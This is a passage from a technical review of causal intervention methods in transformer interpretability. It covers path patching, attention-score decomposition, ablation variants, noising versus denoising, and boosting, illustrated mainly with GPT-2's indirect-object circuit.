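Clamping a single downstream component blocks the routes that pass through it and leaves the rest of the model free to respond. The researcher ablates A twice, once with C free and once with C clamped, and subtracts the second effect from the first. In the example at the start of this section, this gives −6 − (−4) = −2, the part of the effect that passes through C. To choose C, the researcher needs a hypothesis about which component matters, for instance a head suspected of self-repair.

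At the other extreme, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, freeze nothing. They call their method total-effect path patching and used it to study logical reasoning in models with up to 30 billion parameters. It has two main steps:

1. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output from the donor prompt, recompute everything else, and save the receiver's output.
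2. Run the clean prompt again and replace only the receiver's output with the saved one.

If D is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the donor's, the score for a pair of heads is the average of

(D(clean) − D(patched)) / (D(clean) − D(donor))

A score of 0 means the receiver's response to the sender had no effect on the answer, and a score of 1 means it moved the logit difference all the way to its value on the donor prompt.

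In the first step, the sender's change can reach the receiver by any route. One connection Nguyen and colleagues report runs from head (10, 2) to head (14, 23), so any head in layers 11 to 13 could have relayed the change, as could the MLPs in layers 10 to 13. When B writes 3C in the earlier example, this method gives a change of −6 for A and B, which have no direct edge between them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the change can take indirect routes, and they describe the edges in their diagrams as causal dependencies, not verified direct paths. They also note that the receiver's own influence on the answer limits the score, which favors pairs with strong receivers.

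| Method | What changes | What stays frozen | Which routes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation patching | Sender's output | Nothing | All routes from sender to answer |
| Path patching | Sender's output in pass 3, then receiver's input in pass 4 | All other heads in pass 3, nothing in pass 4 | From sender to receiver through the stream and MLPs, then all routes to the answer |
| Edge patching in ACDC | What one component contributes to another's input | Nothing, since the change enters only at the receiver | The edge itself, then all routes from receiver to answer |
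| Pattern-preserving ablation | Sender's output, set to zero | All attention weights | Routes through the stream, values and MLPs |
| Clamping one component | Sender's output | That component's output | All routes that avoid that component |
| Total-effect path patching | Sender's output, then receiver's output in a second run | Nothing | All routes from sender to receiver, then all routes to the answer |

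### Total, direct and controlled direct effects

The standard terms for these quantities come from research on causation in statistics and medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gives general definitions. Let x* be the sender's clean value and x its new value. Let Z(x) be the outputs of the components in between when the sender has value x, and let Y(x, z) be the result when the sender has value x and those components have outputs z.

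total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

controlled direct effect = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), for a chosen z

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

In the example's first model, where B writes 2a + C, removing A has a total effect on B of −6, a natural direct effect of −4 and an indirect effect of −2. Freezing C at its clean value measures the natural direct effect, which for a single prompt equals the controlled direct effect with z set to C's clean value. Holding C at zero or at its average over many prompts gives the controlled direct effect with z set to that value instead.

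Natural direct effects are hard to measure in medicine because they compare how the same patient would fare with and without treatment while every intermediate variable stays as it would have been without treatment. They are much easier to measure in a language model, because the researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary and pass 2 of path patching records Z(x*) exactly.

Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect of changing a component's output, because everything downstream can respond. Some papers use the terms more loosely. *HydraHead* (2026) describes activation patching as measuring each component's direct effect on the output, with all other components at their clean values. That would be true only if the researcher also froze the later components. The name "total-effect path patching" can also mislead, because "total" refers to the sender's effect on the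 receiver, while the score measures the sender's indirect effect on the answer through the receiver.

Pearl also defines path-specific effects, which pass only along a chosen set of routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their version of path patching computes such an effect exactly. To isolate a route, Pearl changes the inputs that some mechanisms receive without fixing the variables themselves. He suggests that controlling inputs is more fundamental to causation than setting outputs. Similarly, a local intervention changes the input to particular components, whereas a global intervention sets a component's output.

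In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and the controlled direct effect is the same whatever value C has. Neither holds in general when components interact. Suppose B writes a × C instead of 2a + C, so that its clean output is 4. Removing A with C frozen at 2 changes B by −4. Leaving A in place but setting C to 0, as if A were missing, also changes B by −4. These direct and indirect effects sum to −8, but the total effect is only −4. The controlled direct effect also depends on C, since removing A has no effect if C is held at 0 throughout.

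Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and who takes aspirin only when treated. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient would take no aspirin. The drug's controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, an experiment that freezes the other heads at their clean values can miss an edge that matters only when those heads change too. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on queries and keys, so the percentages reported for direct and mediated effects in a transformer need not add up to 100.

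## Choosing the token position and the signal

An attention head writes a separate vector at every token of the prompt, and a later head computes each attention score by comparing two tokens. Naming an upstream head and a downstream head therefore doesn't specify the token at which the signal passes between them. An upstream head could affect how much (9, 9) attends from "to" to "Mary" by changing the vector at "to", which supplies the query, or the vector at "Mary", which supplies the key. A researcher who edits only one of these vectors may miss the effect.

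### Two ways to change one attention score

Let x_d and x_s be the normalised vectors at the destination and the source. With the head's query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the attention score is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

This form is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in either vector when the other is fixed. GPT-2 also adds constants to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella absorb these constants into Ω by appending a 1 to each vector.

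Suppose that an upstream head wrote a at the destination and b at the source, both already rescaled for layer normalisation. Removing them changes the score as follows:

a removed: −aᵀ Ω x_s

b removed: −x_dᵀ Ω b

both removed: −aᵀ Ω x_s − x_dᵀ Ω b + aᵀ Ω b

The head's output at one token matters only in combination with what the other token contains. Because of the last term, the two effects are also not additive if a and b match each other.

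A destination edge connects two heads through the destination token, and a source edge connects them through the source token. The S-inhibition heads write at "to", the token from which the name movers attend, so their connections to the name movers are destination edges. Franco and Crovella also found source edges into the name movers, from heads very early in the model that write at the indirect object's token, "Mary". Each edge in their graph therefore specifies the upstream head, the downstream head, the two tokens in the attended pair, and which of those tokens the upstream head wrote at.

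The source edges can be consistent with the reasoning of Wang and colleagues, who expected the key at "Mary" to contain little information specific to the task. Franco and Crovella measured how strongly each token carries the signal that (9, 9) uses to recognise a source, and found that this strength cleanly separated names from other words. Such a signal helps the head find names, but being a name does not distinguish "Mary" from "John". Wang and colleagues' donor prompts also had a name in the same place, so patching from them would probably have left this signal largely intact.

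### Splitting the score into 64 terms

To find the part of a vector that affects the score, Franco and Crovella use the singular value decomposition, a standard operation that writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

There are at most 64 terms because queries and keys have 64 numbers each. The vectors u₁ to u₆₄ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are v₁ to v₆₄. The singular values σ are never negative, and they run from largest to smallest. The score then becomes

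score(d, s) = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x_d)(v_k · x_s)

Each term pairs a direction at the destination with a direction at the source. The term is large and positive when the two tokens have large projections of the same sign onto their respective directions.

A few terms usually account for most of a high score. In one example, head (8, 6) gave a pair of tokens a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83. About six of the 64 terms made up nearly all of that score. The previous-token head (4, 11) mainly used a single term, while the duplicate-token head (3, 0) used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. The number of terms was also small on 256 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the IOI task.

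This sparsity depends on the inputs and does not come from Ω having only a few large singular values. Each head that Franco and Crovella examined used an entirely different set of terms when it was not attending strongly to any token.

Many other bases would also turn the score into a sum, so choosing the singular vectors needs a reason. Franco and Crovella prove that, among single-term matrices of a fixed size, the one that gives a pair of vectors the highest score is built from those two vectors. Training may therefore push the singular vectors towards the features a head has to recognise. The same group later reported in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) that this alignment can occur. This makes the choice plausible, but a head that recognises more than 64 features cannot have a separate singular vector for each. An alternative published in the Transformer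 Circuits Thread in July 2025 expands the score into interactions between pairs of learned features.

### Extracting what the upstream head contributed

For each head and token pair, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest. Suppose a head had only six terms, 12, 9, 3, 1, −2 and −6, which add up to a score of 17. The rule discards −6, −2, 1 and 3, whose sum is −4. Also discarding 9 would make the sum positive, so 12 and 9 remain. In GPT-2 small, the rule typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three.

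Let K be the set of terms that remain, and let o be the upstream head's output at the token in question. The signal is the projection of o onto the directions that these terms use:

destination edge: h = sum over k in K of (u_k · o) u_k

source edge: h = sum over k in K of (v_k · o) v_k

In the score, the left singular vectors, u, multiply x_d and the right singular vectors, v, multiply x_s, so the destination edge uses u and the source edge uses v. Global and local ablations subtract the resulting vector, h, and boosting adds it.

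To rank the upstream heads, Franco and Crovella also need a single number for each. For a destination edge, they compute

contribution = sum over k in K of √σ_k (u_k · o)

and for a source edge they replace u_k with v_k. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged, so they choose the signs that make u_k · x_d positive. A positive contribution then suggests that the upstream head raised the score.

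This is only an estimate. The exact amount that o adds to term k through the destination is σ_k (u_k · o)(v_k · x_s), and the estimate leaves out v_k · x_s. It therefore weights two directions with the same singular value equally, even if the source token lies ten times as far along one as along the other.

The filtering still helped considerably. When Franco and Crovella scored only the signal instead of each head's whole output, head (8, 6) stood out as a contributor to both (9, 9) and (10, 0), and heads (7, 3) and (7, 9) stood out as contributors to (9, 9).

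### Which connections the 2024 trace can miss

Franco and Crovella used these contributions to trace a circuit backwards from the three name movers on 256 prompts. At each step, the procedure finds the heads that contributed to an attention score at either token. If one of those heads attended strongly from the token where it wrote, the procedure repeats the search there.

A head qualifies only if it puts more than 50% of its attention on one source token. This limits each head to one source per destination and excludes heads that divide their attention, for instance between two names. The cutoff may exclude known parts of the IOI circuit on many prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the name movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59, and the S-inhibition heads' attention from the last token to the second "John" averaged 0.51. An S-inhibition head below the cutoff can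 still appear as a contributor, but the trace does not continue to the heads that influenced it.

The trace also ignores attention to the first token of the prompt. Heads normally attend to this token when they have nothing useful to move, so including that attention would add many connections unrelated to the answer. But excluding it hides the signals that keep a head inactive. The rule would also exclude attention to a name at the start of the prompt, such as "John" in "John and Mary went to the store".

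For each token, Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of upstream heads whose contributions add up to at least 70% of the total. If the contributions were 50, 25, 10, 10 and 5, only the two largest would remain. This rule can miss a signal that many heads write in small amounts. Their diagram of redundant paths in the top layers omits one of the four S-inhibition heads, (8, 10). They suggest that such omissions may reflect differences in effect size or in the prompts.

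The 70% refers only to attention heads, so an MLP could write most of a signal without appearing in the graph. The trace also follows only positive contributions, although a few strongly negative terms can determine when a head does not attend to a token. The published graph leaves out edges that appeared fewer than 65 times over the 256 prompts, which removes connections that matter only for a particular wording.

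### Measuring attention relative to other tokens

The 2024 rule uses the score of one token pair at a time, so it keeps a term that adds 10 to every token's score, even though this leaves the attention weights unchanged. The rule can also miss a signal that affects the attention weights. If an S-inhibition head only lowered the score of "John", it would add nothing to the score of "Mary", but head (9, 9) would still attend more to "Mary".

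Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster on their 2025 method, address this with a measure called relative attention:

relative attention(d, s) = score(d, s) − average score of the other source tokens

A term that raises every score by 10 now contributes nothing, and lowering the score of "John" raises the relative attention of "Mary". The measure is linear, so it can still be split into one term for each pair of singular vectors and then among the upstream components. It is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention. The method selects the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the total relative attention, and then the smallest set of upstream contributions that does the same.

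Franco and Crovella also used the method to study attention to the first token. On the IOI task, they found signals responsible for this attention at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B, so the relevant type of edge can differ between models.

Relative attention is still an approximation because it weights all competing tokens equally, while in softmax the strongest competitor matters most. The table shows this for one target token with a scaled score of 5 and three competitors.

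| Competitors' scaled scores | Relative attention | Attention weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.27 |

The last two cases have the same relative attention, but in one the target keeps most of the attention and in the other it loses most of it.

### Removing signals until the attention weight falls

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, another version of their study of prompt-specific circuits, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) test removals by their effect on the attention weight itself. They call the method ACC++, after their 2025 approach, "attention-causal communication".

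1. Choose a head, a destination and a source token with a high attention weight. Decide whether to look for signals at the destination or among the sources.
2. Split the output of every upstream component, including the MLPs and the initial embedding, along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For (9, 9), this gives about 7,500 candidates.
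3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token that the destination can attend to.
4. Give each candidate a single number for its influence on the chosen attention weight.
5. Remove the candidates in order of influence, recalculating the softmax each time, and stop when the weight falls below a threshold.

For destination signals, step 5 edits only the query. A new query changes every score, so the method has to recalculate all the scores to find the new weight. For source signals, step 5 edits the keys of all the available tokens.

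To see why the source edit has to cover all the tokens, suppose that an upstream component marks names, and that this mark adds 3 to the scaled scores of both "Mary" and "John".

| Edit | Scores of "Mary", "John" and "store" | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "John" | Weight on "store" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | less than 0.01 |
| Remove the mark at "Mary" | 2, 4, 0 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
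| Remove the mark at both names | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The component helps both names equally. Without its signal, the head would still favor "Mary" over the other name by a similar margin, but would attend more to words that are not names. Editing "Mary" alone therefore makes the component look decisive in the choice between the two names when it is not. The 2024 source edit changes only the attended token, so it shows only what happens if "Mary" alone loses the signal.

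For step 4, Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that follows the output while its inputs grow gradually from zero to their actual values. Here the inputs are the attention scores, so the path begins with equal attention to every token. If c_j is what a candidate adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight of that token at point t on the path, the candidate's influence is

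(1/8) × integral from t = 0 to 1 of p_s(t) × (c_s − sum over j of c_j p_j(t)) dt

The part in brackets is the difference between what the candidate adds to the chosen source's score and a weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores. The average gives the most weight to the strongest competitors. The difference is zero for a candidate that raises every score equally.

The method calculates these influences only once, although removing a candidate changes the competition for the next. The resulting set is small but may therefore not be the smallest possible. A component outside the set may also have contributed, because the search ends as soon as the weight is low enough.

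The threshold is k/d, where d here is the number of tokens the destination can attend to. Franco and colleagues chose k between 1.5 and 2.5 after inspecting the distribution of attention weights in each model and task, and used 2.5 for the IOI task. The last token of the Mary and John sentence can attend to 14 tokens, so its threshold is about 0.18. Up to five source tokens could exceed this, compared with one under the 50% rule. For the first two tokens of a prompt, k = 2.5 gives a threshold above 1, which no attention weight can reach. "Mary" is the second token in this sentence, so the method can't trace what made an early head attend from it. Lower values of k produce larger graphs, and Franco and colleagues say they have no general rule for choosing k.

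Some newer models, including Pythia and Gemma-2, rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the matrix between x_d and x_s changes with the distance between the tokens. The 2025 method therefore used position-specific matrices. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors first, so each head needs only one decomposition.

ACC++ found signals with fewer dimensions than the 2025 method did, most often just one singular vector. Its circuits also had fewer components and edges on average, and they agreed with earlier reference circuits about as well.

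In a GPT-2 circuit for the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", head (9, 9) attended from the final "to" to "Kelly" because other heads had written matching signals at those two tokens. Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head (8, 6) wrote the same feature at the final "to". Franco and colleagues treat such descriptions as suggestive, because another language model was used to check whether they fit.

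### Queries, keys and values as receivers

None of these three methods follows the values. Path patching can, because its receiver can be a head's query, key or value at a particular token. A query receiver tests a destination edge, while key and value receivers test two different kinds of connection through the source token. Wang and colleagues needed a different kind of receiver at each stage of the IOI circuit:

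| Downstream heads | Receiver | Token | Upstream heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | "to" | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Value | Second "John" | Duplicate-token and induction heads |
| Induction heads | Key | "went", after the first "John" | Previous-token heads |

For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues found that the values mattered most and the queries had no significant direct effect. A trace based only on Ω can still find a duplicate-token head if that head's output also affects the S-inhibition heads' keys, but it would not measure the information passing through the values. Path patching replaces everything the sender contributes to the receiver, so it does not identify the few directions that carry the signal.

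### Circuits with separate token positions

The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit uses only 1.1% of the possible combinations of a head and a token position, because each head matters at particular tokens. An automatic search that gives each edge one score for the whole prompt doesn't show at which tokens the edge matters. If an edge raises the logit difference by 2 at one token and lowers it by 2 at another, its total effect is zero and the search may discard it. If an edge matters at only one token, keeping it at every token makes the circuit larger than necessary.

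In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) search for edges at separate token positions. Because prompts differ in length, the fifth token of one may have a different role from the fifth token of another. They therefore use a schema to divide every prompt into labelled spans with corresponding roles, such as "indirect object" or "second mention of the subject", and the search compares these spans instead of numbered positions. An automatic procedure can generate and apply the schema.

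The choice of spans affects the size of the circuit and how well it reproduces the model's behavior, and Haklay and colleagues know of no single correct way to choose them. The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, because information only passes from earlier tokens to later ones. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", an edge can run from the indirect object (Mary) to the first mention of the subject (John), but this edge is impossible in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". With these labels, the two kinds of prompt need separate circuits.

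The signal between two heads at a given token position can also vary with the prompt. Franco and colleagues compared typical GPT-2 circuits for the two name orders and found that the signals (9, 9) received at the same token had negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. A researcher who extracted h from prompts with one name order and subtracted it in prompts with the other could strengthen the signal instead of removing it.

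## Removing, replacing or strengthening a signal

After choosing a component, a token and perhaps a few directions, a researcher still has to choose what value to put there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an S-inhibition head writes 11 along one direction when the repeated name came second in the list, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and 9 when it came first. The difference of 2 distinguishes the two positions. The shared value of about 10 contains no information about the names, although later components may depend on it as a constant. The possible edits treat the difference and the shared value differently.

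| Edit | Head's output along this direction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 10 | Does it matter how this output differs from the head's average? |
| Resample ablation | 9 or 11, at random | Does it matter that the output comes from this prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without information from this head? |
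| Donor patch | 9 | Does the difference between these two prompts pass through this head? |
| Subtracting the head's projection | 0, with its output in other directions intact | Does what this head adds along this direction matter? |
| Boosting | 22, with its output in other directions intact | Would more of the same signal change the answer? |

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero ablation needs neither a second prompt nor a dataset, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. In the example, zero ablation lowers the output by 11, whereas replacing the activation with the uninformative average would lower the output by only 1. The answer may therefore get worse because the constant was lost.

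Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the result depends on which prompts go into the average. If the repeated name came second in all of them, the mean would be 11 and the ablation would do nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts that contained three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt, so the new value is always one that the head produces. But a single resampled value is not neutral. In the example, half of the draws leave the output unchanged, and the other half replace it with the value for the wrong position.

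The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks (2026)* lists zero, mean and interchange ablation as interventions for finding circuits. Interchange ablation is another name for a donor patch. The donor is usually a prompt that differs as little as possible from the clean prompt but has a different correct answer.

### Missing information and misleading information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement value can hurt a model. It can delete information that later components need, or insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. The resampled 9 in the example does both, removing the evidence that the repeated name came second and adding evidence that the name came first. Spoofing can also produce a combination of values that never occurred in training, a problem discussed in a later section.

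A researcher who wants to know how much a component contributes usually cares about deletion. Li and Janson therefore ask how well the model could have done without the component, and look for the replacement value that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the fixed value a on every prompt, with the intact model's own predictions as the target. Optimal ablation uses

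a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the constant a*, which minimizes g. If a method draws its value A at random, independently of the prompt, its average loss is the average of g(A), which cannot be lower than g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A is always the same. Since a* contains no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

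That extra damage was large on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP with six methods and compared the increases in loss.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with donor patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over donor prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
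| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Donor patching | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of zero rather than the missing information. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently than donor patching did. Optimal ablation and donor patching gave similar results, so a well-chosen donor may be enough where one exists. For many tasks, though, it is hard to construct a second prompt that differs only in the information of interest. Li and Janson call donor patching a partial ablation because the donor shares most of its words with the clean prompt, so its activations may still contain useful information.

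There is no formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which requires a separate optimisation for every component. The benchmark *MIB (2025)* uses the same approach to compare methods of finding circuits, with up to 1,000 training steps per component, and then uses the learned vectors in place of the donor values that other searches use. It minimises the language-modelling loss on the task instead of the deviation from the intact model, so if a component normally hurts performance on the task, the learned value can make the model perform better than the intact one.

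### Subtracting what one head wrote

When Franco and Crovella subtract the signal h, they in effect zero-ablate one upstream head, but only in the directions that the downstream head uses. This removes any constant part of the upstream head's output in those directions along with the informative part.

Subtracting a head's projection onto the directions removes only what that head wrote along them. Suppose the stream at "to" contains 6 along one of these directions, of which (8, 6) wrote 3, (7, 9) wrote 2, and the initial vector supplied 1. Subtracting the projection of (8, 6) leaves 3, whereas removing the direction from the stream altogether would leave 0. The downstream head can therefore keep working after the subtraction even if it depends entirely on this direction, because half of the original amount remains.

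When contributions have opposite signs, the subtraction can also flip the sign of what the downstream head reads. If (7, 9) had written −2, the total would be 2, and subtracting the 3 that (8, 6) wrote would leave −1. Subtracting one head's projection tests that head's contribution, while removing the whole direction tests whether the downstream head depends on anything written along it.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

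A donor patch can work in either direction between two prompts. Most of the patches described so far copy a value from a donor prompt, often called the corrupted prompt, into a run on the clean prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and use it to find activations that are necessary to maintain the right answer. Denoising copies a value from the clean run into a run on the corrupted prompt, to find activations that are sufficient to restore the right answer.

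The two can differ completely. Suppose components A and B each equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a third component combines them in one of three ways.

| Combination | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND gate, corrupting A in the clean run (noising) destroys the result, so A is necessary. Restoring A in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect, because B is still corrupted. In the OR gate, restoring A is enough to recover the result, but corrupting it in the clean run makes no difference, because B still works. A researcher who only used noising would miss both inputs of the OR gate, and one who only used denoising would miss both inputs of the AND gate. When the contributions add, A can be found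 with either method.

Corrupting A in the clean run and restoring B in the corrupted run both give the gate the inputs A = 0 and B = 1. The two experiments lead to different conclusions because the researcher compares the first result with the clean run and the second with the corrupted run.

Restoring a single late component can also make the rest of a circuit look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as important, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is sufficient because the head and both words already contributed to that value in the clean run. A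 component identified by denoising is therefore sufficient given the rest of the model and a value from a complete clean run.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then use the differences between the two results to identify the type of gate. An edge found only with noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only with denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found with both belongs to a sum. Both searches must be equally strict, or some edges of a sum will look like part of an AND or OR gate. In the models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the task required.

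Most automatic searches use only noising. For an OR gate with inputs A and B, a search that leaves discarded edges patched, as ACDC does, typically finds only one input. If the search tests A first, patching A changes nothing, so A stays patched. Patching B then destroys the result, so the search keeps B. If it tested B first, it would keep A. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's answers but omit a path that the model could equally well have used.

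A set of heads can also do well when its signal is removed but worse when it is replaced. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long sequences of letters and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when a sequence contained 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of the reverse. They scored each set of heads by how much of this change disappeared when they set the heads' outputs to zero, and by how closely they could reproduce the change by swapping in average outputs from the other condition, in both directions. The second score is 1 for a perfect match. For sequences with all the Cs first, 12 heads chosen on both scores removed 65.5% of the change and had a match of 0.76. Another method chose 12 heads that removed 70.4% but had a match of only 0.65.

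Li and colleagues explain why neither result implies the other. Zeroing heads can disrupt the model without moving it towards the opposite condition, and patching can change the answer even when other components would preserve it after an ablation. They use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for these two tests, and do not infer that the chosen heads would work as a circuit on their own.

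### What boosting adds

Ablation compares the normal amount of a signal with none of it. Boosting adds a third measurement, with twice the normal amount.

When ablating a signal harms the model, boosting the signal helps to rule out the explanation that any change of that size at that place would have done so. Boosting changes the output by the same amount as ablation but in the opposite direction. If any such change were harmful, boosting would probably lower the logit difference too. For most of the edges that Franco and Crovella tested, ablation lowered the logit difference and boosting raised it. These opposite effects support a graded causal influence, in which the model's preference for the right name grows with the amount of signal.

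Boosting a signal is, on its own, weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Suppose a later neuron activates only when its input exceeds 3, and the upstream head supplies 2. Removing the signal changes nothing, because the neuron is inactive either way. Doubling the signal raises the input to 4 and activates the neuron. The boost has an effect even though the model did not rely on the signal on this prompt. Establishing reliance requires an edit that takes the signal away.

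An intervention can also reduce a signal by degrees. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to maximize the probability of the correct text. It trains one set of gates with a slight push towards 1 and another with a slight push towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times facilitates the task, a head whose gate stays low both times interferes with it, and a head whose gate follows the push is irrelevant.

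In tests on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ablating the facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and ablating the interfering heads made it more probable. Because no gate can exceed 1, the method cannot find heads whose output would help if it were stronger.

A head's classification also depended on the other gates. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten training runs. Far fewer had the same role in every run, and on the syntax and common-sense tasks, fewer than 5% of heads in most models were facilitating every time. Whether a head is necessary may therefore depend on which other heads are active.

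### Why ablation and boosting need not mirror each other

Even when a signal has a graded influence, adding it and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. The softmax function in attention is one reason. If a head can attend to only two tokens, and the scaled score of one is higher than that of the other by g, its attention weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose that an upstream head contributes 3 to this gap. Ablation lowers the gap by 3, and boosting raises it by 3.

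| Gap in the clean run | Clean weight | Weight after ablation | Weight after boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.269 |

At a gap of 4, the token already receives almost all the attention, so boosting can raise its weight by only 0.017, while ablation lowers it by 0.251, about fifteen times as much. At a gap of 0, ablation lowers the weight by as much as boosting raises it. At a gap of −4, ablation has almost no effect because the head was hardly attending to the token, but boosting raises the weight from 0.018 to 0.269.

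If ablating a signal has revealed its influence, a weak response to boosting it is not evidence against that influence, because the attention weight may already have been near its maximum. Nor does a strong response show that the signal mattered in the clean run.

Real name movers often fall between these extremes. Their average weight on the indirect object is 0.59. If a head starts from that weight and the other tokens' scores do not change, subtracting 3 from the scaled score lowers the weight to 0.07, and adding 3 raises it to 0.97. The ablation therefore changes the weight clearly more (−0.52) than the strengthening does (+0.38).

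Smaller edits reduce the asymmetry. At a gap of 4, subtracting 0.3 lowers the attention weight by 0.006 and adding 0.3 raises it by 0.005. The attention score, unlike the weight, has no upper limit. If the key stays fixed, adding a vector to the query's normalised input or subtracting it changes the score by equal and opposite amounts. Researchers can record scores, weights and logits to find the stage at which the effects stop being equal and opposite.

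### A common scale for replacement values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, put replacement values on a single scale and measured the response at several points along it. Their method needs pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. For a component with the value a(x) on the prompt under study and a(x') on its partner, they define the midpoint m and the contrast Δ:

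m = (a(x) + a(x')) / 2

Δ = a(x') − a(x)

A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the clean value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Lowering the dose from +1 to −1 gradually replaces the signal for one answer with the signal for the other.

The S-inhibition head from the start of this section shows where common edits fall on this scale. Its values are 11 and 9, so the midpoint is 10.

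| Edit | Dose on the prompt with value 11 | Dose on the prompt with value 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | −10 | +10 |
| Doubling the whole output | +12 | −8 |
| Doubling only the difference from the midpoint | +2 | +2 |

Zero ablation does not remove the distinction between the prompts in a controlled way. On one prompt it pushes a head's output far past its value on the partner prompt, and on the other it pushes the output equally far the other way. Doubling the whole output has the same problem in reverse, so it may not strengthen the information of interest. To strengthen that information, the researcher would have to double only the output's difference from the midpoint between the two prompts' values.

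Mean ablation is neutral in this example because the midpoint happens to equal the average over the dataset. If another pair of prompts gave the values 10.4 and 10.2, replacing both with 10 would give the first prompt a dose of −3, because the formula divides by a very small contrast. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose from mean ablation averaged about 0 over balanced sets of prompts but reached 5.1 in magnitude on individual pairs. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the median dose was close to 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head (9, 6), compared with 8% for head (9, 9).

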